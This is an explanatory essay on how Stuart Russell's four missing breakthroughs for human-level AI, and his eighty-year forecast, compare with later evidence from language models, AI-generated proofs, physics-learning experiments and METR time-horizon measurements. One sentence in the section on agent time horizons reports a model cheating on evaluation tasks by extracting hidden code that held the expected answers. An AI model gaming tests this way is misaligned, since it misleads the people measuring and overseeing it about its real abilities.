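# Stuart Russell's List of Breakthroughs Needed for Human-Level AI, and How It Has Held Up

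## What did Russell say was missing, and when did he expect it?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In October 2019 he published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a book for general readers about how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. In the third chapter, on pages 76 to 93, he named four abilities that AI still lacked and argued that more money and faster hardware would not supply them. With some reluctance, he also gave a rough estimate of how far off machines more capable than people were.

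### The basic terms

Russell's standard is human-level AI, by which he means a general-purpose system that can do whatever a human can do. Others call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superintelligent AI exceeds human ability across the board. In an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Russell doubted that machines would ever be merely equal to humans. He argued that once a machine can read at all, it can read every book ever written, so a system that had only just matched humans in its weakest ability would already be well ahead of them in others.

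Many of Russell's examples in 2019 came from game-playing programs, but today's leading systems are large language models. These are neural networks (mathematical circuits with adjustable connection strengths) that developers train to predict the next word in a text, and then train further to make them useful. "Large" refers to the number of adjustable values, or parameters, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

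Scaling means improving such a model with more parameters, data and computing power while keeping the method much the same. It is attractive because the gains are regular. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives the usual form of the scaling law, in which prediction error l falls with the number of parameters N roughly as l(N) ∝ N^(−α), where the exponent α determines how fast the error falls. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in parameters would cut the remaining error by about a fifth. Faith in these laws drove much of the investment in AI during the 2020s.

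Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. Developers now use it to make reasoning models, by rewarding a model for solving problems correctly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models as working through a long chain of intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

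### Why more data and bigger computers would not do

Russell wrote that human-level AI is not a matter of spending money on "more engineers, more data, and bigger computers". He was responding to charts, popular with some futurists, that project the growth of computing power and mark the dates when machines will overtake the brains of an insect, a mouse and a human. He called these charts meaningless because "faster machines just give you the wrong answer more quickly".

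Though wary of making predictions, Russell then predicted that a team of AI's leading experts with unlimited resources would fail if asked to combine the best ideas of the day into a single human-level system. Their system would break in the real world because it could not understand what was going on, foresee the consequences of its actions, or grasp what people wanted in a given situation. Russell argued that researchers can work back from these failures to the problems they still have to solve. He called the solutions conceptual breakthroughs, meaning new ideas about how to build intelligence.

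Nobody had run this experiment, so the prediction rests on Russell's judgement of the methods of 2019. It also covers only the ideas that existed then. If a well-funded team later succeeds, a defender of Russell can reply that the team had a new idea, and the dispute moves to what counts as one. Russell's own standard was strict. He told Ford that Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a "demo" of algorithms designed thirty years earlier, running on better hardware. He took the same view of recent successes in perception and speech recognition, where engineers had combined ideas from the late 1980s and early 1990s with large datasets and modern machines.

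That history also weakens Russell's argument. He called it "something of a surprise" that researchers had possessed the tools for machine perception for decades without using them properly. In the book he ranked speech recognition and visual object recognition among the most important open problems in AI, and reported that machines now matched people at them by some measures. Old ideas, combined with data and hardware, had therefore been mostly enough for perception. His argument holds only if the remaining gaps are different in kind.

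### The four missing abilities

Russell began with language and common sense. People pass on most of what they know in words, so a machine that really understood text could learn what people have accumulated over thousands of years instead of rediscovering it from raw sensory data. But understanding text already requires knowledge, which comes largely from reading, so a program that misreads picks up errors that make it misread more. He suspected that no single idea would solve this problem.

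The next breakthrough on Russell's list was the cumulative learning of concepts and theories, which means using what one has already learned to learn more, as scientists do. Russell thought that no learner could get from humanity's raw observations to modern physics in one step, and that the only plausible way was to build up many layers of concepts, each based on earlier ones. The deep learning systems of 2019 relied mostly on data, and their designers could give them only weak forms of prior knowledge.

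One breakthrough on Russell's list is the discovery of abstract actions, which are high-level steps, such as buying a plane ticket, that each stand for many smaller ones. Nobody could plan a long trip one muscle movement at a time. People manage because their language and culture give them a library of high-level steps. In 2019, algorithms could already plan with such a library if a human provided it, but researchers had no general method for a machine to build one itself. Russell believed this ability was "the most important step needed" to reach human-level AI.

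The last item on Russell's list was managing mental activity, or metareasoning, which means deciding what to think about and for how long. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does this in a small way when it chooses which line of play to examine next, but it chooses among computations of only one kind. An agent in the real world has an almost infinite choice of actions and has to mix many kinds of thinking. According to Russell, no one knew how to divide effort among those kinds of thinking so as to reach good decisions quickly.

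Russell wrote that once researchers had solved these problems, "there may be more, but not very many more". After going through the four, he added that it was not obvious that anything else of great significance was missing, though only building the system would show whether this was true. He applied this judgement only to how effectively a system achieves its objectives. The later chapters discuss whether those objectives would suit human beings, which nothing on the list addresses.

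Russell's prediction about the team of experts seems to conflict with his remark that a method for discovering actions could arrive "any moment, just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way". If the most important missing step might need only a new combination of existing ideas, leading experts with unlimited resources seem like the right people to find it. Perhaps Russell would count the right combination as a breakthrough in itself. That would make his claims consistent, but it would also make a new idea much harder to distinguish from good engineering.

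### Eighty years

Russell's forecast dates from a 2015 meeting of the World Economic Forum, where someone asked him when superintelligent AI might appear. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to those present, but Russell still prefaced his answer with "Strictly off the record." He suggested that, barring catastrophes, it would probably happen in his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, a *Daily Telegraph* article cited him by name and included pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

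In the book, Russell gave the timeline in his remark as "say, eighty years". He called this considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's view, since in recent surveys most active researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century.

Russell's estimate is for superintelligent AI, and he gave no separate date for any of the four abilities. "Probably" within a lifetime sets an outer limit rather than a most likely year, so an early arrival would not contradict it, though it would fit poorly with his describing himself as conservative. The eighty years end in 2095 if counted from the meeting, or in 2099 if counted from publication. His estimate is not quite comparable with his colleagues' because the surveys he cited concerned human-level AI. Russell also blurred this distinction. When Ford asked whether he expected AGI in his own lifetime, he gave the same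 answer about his children and admitted to hedging, since medicine might lengthen their lives considerably.

Russell usually refused to give dates, partly because of the field's forecasting record. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Russell credits Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) with tracking down the original sources. In context, Simon's forecast is easier to defend than Minsky's. As Muehlhauser noted, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have been predicting human-level AI.

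Russell's next reason was that there is no clear threshold. Machines already outperformed people in some areas, and he expected superhuman systems for biomedical research or corporate planning well before anyone built a completely general superintelligence. These narrower systems would raise many of the same problems.

His remaining reason was that nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. He quoted John McCarthy, another founder of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take between five and 500 years. Russell's favourite example, which he had already used in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), an article for *Scientific American*, comes from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting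 in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and came up with the nuclear chain reaction. The following year he filed a secret patent for a reactor.

### Overnight ideas and breathing space

The Szilard story suggests that superintelligence could surprise everyone. Yet Russell was "fairly confident" that there was "some breathing space", because several major breakthroughs still lay ahead. If each of them is as unpredictable as Szilard's, why was he confident?

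Russell could expect surprise breakthroughs and still doubt that the full set would arrive soon. Suppose that each of four breakthroughs has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in a given decade, independently of the others. The chance of at least one in that decade is then about 34%, while the chance of all four is one in ten thousand. But if a single method with a one-in-ten chance of arriving could supply all four, the chance of getting them all would also be one in ten, and the number of missing breakthroughs would be no reason to expect a longer wait. Russell's own description gives some reason to think the breakthroughs are linked. A machine that could read would acquire the prior knowledge that cumulative learning needs, and he expected a system that discovered new concepts and actions to get faster at discovering more.

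Russell's remarks about the pace of research also suggest a wait shorter than eighty years. He told Ford that the missing breakthroughs were comparable in magnitude to a dozen that AI had seen over the previous sixty years. At that rate of one every five years, four more would take about twenty. Russell did not make this calculation, and he thought the rate was likely to be high, given the money and talent entering the field. His eighty-year figure seems to reflect caution rather than his theory, which allows almost any date.

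### A second wording of the list

A month after the book came out, Russell again named four breakthroughs in *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview by Michael Wiederstein (2019) for getAbstract, a company that summarises books. Language, cumulative learning and the management of thinking reappeared with little change. In place of the discovery of actions, he named systems capable of "reasoning and planning over long time scales", which he called the most important area. He said AlphaGo could think 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor-control decisions. People manage this by thinking at dozens of levels of abstraction, he said, which machines were mostly unable to create.

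Russell clearly saw the two wordings as connected, with inventing high-level actions as the means and long-range planning as the result. But a machine could satisfy one and fail the other. Anyone can check whether a system has completed a week-long project. If it did so using steps learned from human writing, it would meet much of what Russell asked for in the interview. In the book he also asked for machines that discover useful actions for themselves, including some that have no name in any human language. The verdict on the item he cared about most therefore depends in large part on which wording one uses.

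Russell made four claims, and evidence about one does not settle the others. He said machines lacked four particular abilities, and researchers can test current systems for each. He also said these abilities would require new ideas. Even if a system had all four, people could still disagree about whether its makers had found a new method or scaled up an old one. His belief that the list was nearly complete is harder to check early, because an overlooked ability may become apparent only when systems have most of the others and still fall short. His timescale of eighty years runs almost to the end of the century, so for now one can only ask whether it still seems reasonable.

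## Can machines now understand language and build on what they learn?

### Language and common sense

Russell described a chicken-and-egg situation in which a program needs knowledge to read text and needs to read text to gain knowledge. Ideally, a program would start with easy text and use what it learned to read harder text. Russell argued that this usually fails, and cited NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learning project at Carnegie Mellon University. Between 2010 and 2018, NELL collected over 120 million beliefs from English text on the web. Some were correct, such as that the Maple Leafs play hockey, and others were false, such as that Nepal is a country also known as the United States. NELL assigned high confidence to only 3 percent of its beliefs, and human experts regularly had to remove the worst ones.

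Russell thought it would help to supply a good deal of hand-coded knowledge, represent facts in more detail and handle uncertainty about meaning better. Large language models got round the problem without hand-coded facts. NELL interpreted new sentences using facts it had extracted from earlier ones. A language model in training predicts the next word without having to determine what the sentence asserts, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word the writer actually used more likely. Because the correction comes from the text rather than from the program's earlier conclusions, early mistakes do not compound. The model acquires knowledge because knowledge improves its predictions. For example, a model that has learned nothing about skating will do badly at finishing a sentence about why skaters avoid gravel. Grammar, word meanings and facts improve together,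 so the model does not have to learn to read before it acquires knowledge, or the other way round.

One drawback of this method is that it trains the model to predict the next word somebody wrote, whether or not the text is true. Another is that the model ends up with no list of beliefs that an expert could go through and correct.

Russell illustrated the need for common sense with a question from a fourth-grade science test, which asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass would be best for a roller-skate race. A machine has to work out that people wear the skates, that they skate on the surface, and what "best" means for a race. He mentioned Project Aristo, at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, as a serious effort to build systems that could pass such exams. In September 2019, weeks before the book came out, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the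 N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that Aristo had scored 91.6% on eighth-grade questions and over 83% on twelfth-grade ones. In 2016 the best system scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam. On three recent fourth-grade exams, the level of the roller-skate question, Aristo averaged 92.8%. Russell's page proofs are dated early August, so the news probably came too late for him to use.

These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam and just under half of the fourth-grade one. Within that limit, they are fairly reliable. When Clark and colleagues trained a version on the answer options without the questions, it got only 38% right, against 25% for random guessing. When they added four more wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool the system, scores fell by about 10%. Aristo combined eight question-answering programs, some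 of which searched text or reasoned over stored facts, but those built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa contributed most to the result. Those models had learned by filling in missing words, a task closely related to next-word prediction. The method that would solve most of Russell's reading problem was already beating the alternatives on his example while his book was in production.

Russell's harder test was to read every document available up to the end of 1973 and assess, with explanations, the probable outcome of the impeachment process against President Nixon. Language models now routinely combine information from many documents, which IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could not do. But their training text includes Nixon's resignation in August 1974, so a fair test needs a model trained only on text from before 1974.

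Researchers have built such models for earlier dates. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They chose that date because American copyright has expired on works up to then, which suggests that a library up to 1973 would be hard to assemble. They also measured how unexpected nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more unexpected, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. This shows how far the world had changed from the one described in the training text, but Russell asked for a forecast with reasons. Some later text also got past the date filter, so an earlier version of the model had information about Roosevelt's New Deal. A leak like that would invalidate a forecasting test. Even without leaks, a Watergate test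 would prove little on its own, because a good analyst in 1973 might have given Nixon's resignation one chance in three, and a single outcome cannot show whether that estimate was right.

Current models still often guess when they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it counts how often the model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from October, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate leaves out every question a model got right, so a model that knew almost everything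 could still score badly. It therefore measures restraint, not common sense or breadth of knowledge. Since these are all large language models, the range from 4% to 59% suggests that frequent guessing depends more on how developers train and set up a model than on any fixed limit of learning from text. Current models still have some of NELL's difficulty in telling good beliefs from bad ones, but less than NELL had.

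### What cumulative learning requires

Russell's main example of cumulative learning is the detection of gravitational waves. On September 14, 2015, ripples from two black holes that had merged about 1.4 billion years earlier reached the Earth and distorted space by about one part in 2.5 sextillion, like changing the distance to the nearest star by the width of a human hair. LIGO's detectors in Washington State and Louisiana picked up the signal, and its researchers knew what shape of wave to look for because they had calculated it from general relativity. That theory rested on concepts developed over centuries, such as mass, force and the electromagnetic field.

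Russell observed that later scientists never had the sensory experiences of earlier ones, only their books and papers. This helps the case for language models, which train on many of the same books and papers and so start with most of the layers of knowledge already in place. The case also depends on evidence that they can add new layers.

Russell thought that to build on what it learns, a machine must be able to choose what is relevant to a problem. The masses of the black holes matter when modeling the LIGO signal, for example, while the day of the week and the baseball schedule matter when modeling traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), called this kind of background knowledge an overhypothesis, because it determines which hypotheses are worth considering. A language model can easily list the influences on traffic,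 since people have written about them, but choosing what is relevant to a problem nobody has written about is a harder test.

A learner must also invent concepts. Russell imagined a robot that watches people play backgammon and notices that they sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two. Without a new concept, it needs a list of the six rolls that allow this: 1-1, 2-2, 3-3, 4-4, 5-5 and 6-6. If it defines "doubles" as a roll (x, y) in which x = y, a single rule covers them all. With n-sided dice the list would have n entries, but the rule would stay the same length and would apply to rolls the robot had never seen. Programs could already do this in simple cases in 2019, but in complicated theories the number of concepts a program might define becomes enormous. Russell was intrigued that, despite this, deep networks found useful features such as eyes and stripes in images using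 very simple learning methods. He thought understanding how they did it might help solve the problem for science.

### New proofs and new concepts

The best evidence that machines can add to human knowledge comes from mathematics. According to Fortune (2026), AI's progress on unsolved problems has compounded since mid-2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Two months later AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial functions have polynomial inverses.

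OpenAI then released a batch of results in theoretical computer science. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most excited by a new lower bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Another result concerned whether playing many copies of a quantum game at once steadily reduces the chance of winning them all. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalled spending a couple of years of graduate school on that question, which led to some of his proudest work.

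In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, under the usual assumptions, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

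A new construction is not necessarily a new concept in Russell's sense. "Doubles" is useful because other rules can refer to it, whereas a construction might be used in one proof and never again. One test is whether later work builds on the construction, and some work has already built on the May result. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson describes mathematicians who constructed a further counterexample, doing almost all the work themselves but drawing directly on the AI's disproof.

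Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily* on whether AI can make Einstein-style breakthroughs, reports the views of Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT. He called the May result a real conceptual advance because the model had introduced some small new abstractions instead of simply searching by brute force. But he added that, unlike Einstein, it had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The comparison with Einstein sets a higher standard than Russell's, since in Russell's account many researchers developed the concept of the electron in small steps. By Russell's standard, AI has already contributed to the growth of mathematics, though the Unique Games proof is too recent for anyone to know how widely its ideas will spread.

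### Can models discover theories about the world?

Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that discovery in physics takes more than generalisation and deduction. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but could not come up with those assumptions itself, because Einstein had too little data to find them by generalising and could not have deduced them from anything more basic. The mathematical results do not refute this, since Zahavy had already granted that AI was rapidly mastering formal proof. But they make it harder to separate deduction from invention, because thinking of a new construction takes more than following the rules of logic.

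*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tries to put a mathematical limit on discovery. Let D be the training data, U the statements that do not appear in it, T the true statements, and f the probability a model assigns to the statements it might produce. The paper derives

E[f(T ∩ U) | D] ≤ max over s in U of P(s ∈ T | D).

The expected share of a model's output that consists of unseen truths is no larger than the probability, given the data, that the most likely unseen statement is true. If true statements are very rare, and the data do not make any unseen statement much more likely than the rest, the limit is about e^(−m), where m measures how rare they are. The assumption about the data is the weak point, because a good theory makes some unseen statements very likely, as Newton's laws do for predictions of next year's eclipses. The paper's answer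 to part of this objection is that discoveries often come from plausible guesses, not from straightforward deduction. Even so, models produced the proofs of 2026, which were not in any training data. The limit may still apply where the evidence does not make some unseen statements much more likely than others.

In February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed testing this more directly by training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. According to Zhang, the independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with *Machina Mirabilis*, a model trained only on text from before 1900. Hla described physical phenomena to the model and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which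 is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed and imitated the language of old physics books.

Such failures are weak evidence about the best current models, because the historical models are small and learn from poor text. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, training on conventional machine transcriptions of old books gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Their model's training text included almost nothing from the computer age, but when given examples it could write a few computer programs, all of them single lines or small changes. In the most interesting case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

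It is hard to tell whether a modern model has discovered something or remembered it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two theories, such as Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether, was the true reinterpretation of the evidence. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the descriptions used the real names, but its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, when the researchers renamed everything. Relativity was the exception, at 100% in both versions, because the model could recognise the formula even with different letters. The model is small by current standards, but the result shows that recall can easily be mistaken for scientific judgement.

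### Orbits without gravity

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests avoiding this problem with artificial worlds whose laws are not described in the model's training data. In one of the best-known experiments of this kind, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) simulated ten million solar systems. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' positions. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained only on coordinates. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

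They then tested whether the transformer had learned the law Newton inferred from orbits, that the force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r². They trained it a little further to output forces, then used a program that searches for simple formulas to find a law that fit its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison program that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer had apparently learned shortcuts for predicting orbits rather than a general theory that it could apply to forces.

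Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had fed in the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network began with no information about which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given 100 past positions, their network learned Kepler's description of orbits, and its internal activity represented the features of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. Given only the last two positions, it represented Newton's forces instead, with an R² of about 0.999.

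Two positions are enough because, over a short interval, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its current one and the one before. The researchers, not the network, supplied this knowledge that only the recent past matters, which Goodman would call an overhypothesis. When the network was given the longer history, training did not favor Newton's law, since fitting an ellipse to many noisy points gave better predictions. The experiment therefore supports Russell on relevance more than on concepts, because a general-purpose network could form the concept of force, but only after people had narrowed its input. The network also never wrote the law down, and the researchers found the forces inside it because they knew what to look for.

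These small networks had been trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. A current model might well do better, but its training data would include text about Newton, so it might succeed only by recognising the problem.

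### Learning from experience

Russell measured machines against both the scientific community and ordinary people learning over their own lifetimes. A scientific community can accumulate knowledge in its publications even if each member forgets a great deal. AI can already contribute to this, since people and later models can use its published proofs. To learn over a lifetime, a single system must keep what it learns from its own experience and learn faster because of it. Researchers call this continual learning, and the case that current models can do it is much weaker. NELL kept learning for eight years, despite its faults, but developers usually train a language model in bulk and then fix its parameters, so using the model does not change them.

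There are several ways to make up for this. A model can keep notes and reread them later, which suits anything it can put into words. Russell describes science as something people pass on in writing, which suggests that notes can preserve much of what a model learns. But notes do not give the model the judgement that a person develops through months of practice in a job. A long context, meaning a large amount of text that the model can take into account at once, lets it use past work in more detail. The model learns from the examples in that text, as the pre-1931 model did with computer programs, but loses what it learned when the text is gone.

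Retraining makes lasting changes, but the developer has to decide when to do it and which experiences to include. It also does not guarantee that new learning will build on old. In the orbit experiment, the model could predict where planets go almost perfectly, yet it did not learn the law of force. Vafa and colleagues did find a clear benefit in the board game Othello, where networks had to learn to judge which player had more pieces on the board from the list of moves alone. A transformer trained from scratch was right 75% of the time, while one that had already learned to predict moves reached 96%. Earlier learning can therefore help a great deal, depending on what the model learned the first time. Notes and long contexts are good substitutes for remembering facts and instructions, but neither they nor retraining yet amount to the steady growth in understanding that Russell had in mind.

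## Can machines now invent useful actions and direct their own thinking?

### Why long plans need large steps

Russell estimated that doing a PhD takes about a trillion separate motor commands. No machine could plan them one at a time, because even a task of 12 steps, with 10 choices at each, has 10¹² (a trillion) possible sequences. Suppose the planner instead first picks three abstract actions, again from 10 choices each, and then works out each one as four small steps. It has 10³ = 1,000 outlines to compare and 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 ways to fill in the parts of the outline it picks, so it examines 31,000 possibilities instead of a trillion.

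Abstract actions reduce the work of planning only if the planner can judge an outline before filling it in and can fill in each part separately. A traveller who books the cheapest flight, for example, may land after the last train has left and have to change a part of the plan that seemed settled. This seldom happens with a good set of abstract actions, which is partly why good sets are hard to find.

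An abstract action also needs a situation in which it can start, a way of carrying it out, and a point at which it ends. For example, a robot can start walking only if it is upright, and it has to recognise when it has arrived. AI researchers often call these reusable routines "options". If people supplied a hierarchy of such actions, the algorithms of 2019 could start carrying out a plan while its later parts were still vague.

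Russell said that a way to build the hierarchy was still missing, and illustrated this with a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors. Reinforcement learning could already teach such a robot to stand up by rewarding it for getting its head farther from the ground, but whoever chose that reward already knew what standing was. Russell wanted the robot to discover for itself that standing up is useful because it makes it possible to walk, shake hands or see over a wall. He wanted the same for opening doors, tying knots and cooking dinner. The most promising lead he mentioned was a 2018 DeepMind paper on the video game Quake III, which described a system that "constructs a temporally hierarchical representation space". He admitted he was not completely sure what this meant.

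### Borrowed actions and discovered ones

Language models largely avoided the problem of inventing actions by learning the ones people already have. Russell pointed out that this stock of actions grows. In 1910 nobody could just buy a plane ticket, and getting a seat meant research, letters and negotiations with aviation pioneers. A model trained on modern text learns "buy a plane ticket" as a single step, along with descriptions of how to do it and what usually comes before and after. In discussing actions, Russell focuses on what a robot could discover for itself and does not consider learning actions from text, although this approach follows quite naturally from his account of how people acquire theirs.

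The borrowed library of actions helps a lot in office work, where most actions have names and many have written instructions. It helps the robot much less, because nobody writes down the motor currents that make a particular robot stand up. It also cannot contain an action that nobody has thought of.

Some evidence suggests that networks can also form abstract actions without borrowing the names. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) looked for such actions inside networks trained only to predict the next small action. They used a simple grid world and a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, whose joints the network had to control. In both, an agent had to visit coloured places in a certain order while avoiding walls. The training data recorded what expert agents saw and did,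 but not which colour they were heading for, and contained no rewards. The researchers could still read the agent's current destination from the grid-world network's internal activity, with more certainty as the agent moved.

They then froze the network and added another, the metacontroller, which steers the first by adjusting its internal activity. At each moment the metacontroller can keep its current instruction or replace it, according to the rule

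z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_(t−1).

Here z_t is the code for the current instruction, z̃_t is a proposed new one, and β_t is a switch between 0 and 1. The metacontroller was given no labels marking where one stage of a journey ended and the next began. It was trained to reproduce the experts' actions, with access to the whole recorded journey. By the end of training, β_t stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped towards 1 almost exactly when the expert changed destination. The metacontroller's instructions had become abstract actions such as "go to blue", each with a point at which it ended.

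The next test used longer journeys, with the colours in new orders and a reward only for completing the whole sequence. The original network, which chose one small action at a time, succeeded about once in a million attempts, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead applied reinforcement learning to the choice of abstract actions, it achieved a high success rate. None of the methods they compared it with learned the tasks within a million attempts. One of these methods trained both networks together from the start, and its metacontroller typically switched only once, at the beginning of a journey.

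This comes close to the method Russell said was missing, but the experts in the training data were already walking from colour to colour. The network recovered their actions, whereas Russell's robot would have to invent its own with nobody to watch. The researchers had also built their worlds out of subgoals, which guaranteed a neat hierarchy to find. They warned that the controlled setting might partly explain such a large advantage, and left larger models and tasks to future work.

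### How far ahead can agents work?

Russell expected a machine with this ability to look further into the future than people can. The best-known measure of progress in that direction comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives AI agents tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success p to the time t that people needed. The curve has roughly the form

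p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

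When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, there were relatively few that the newest models could not do. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. After adding tasks that would take people far longer, it published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

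The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into one of 17 hours or 92. Equal multiples of the horizon may also not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

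Cheating also distorts the results. METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. Each one is self-contained and has a clear test of success, whereas most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge of what has happened before. Figures from inside the AI companies are lower. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that when OpenAI measured success rates, its agents completed without help only 46% of research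 tasks lasting two to four hours. Results varied greatly with the kind of work, as the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of finished models).

If agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, their horizon on OpenAI's own work is perhaps a tenth of a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even wider gap at 80% reliability, with the horizons suggested by METR's chart 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred those horizons from models' scores on a general index of capability, not from METR's direct measurements, so the exact multiples are doubtful. The direction of the gap is unsurprising, since METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

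The newest models have not closed this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

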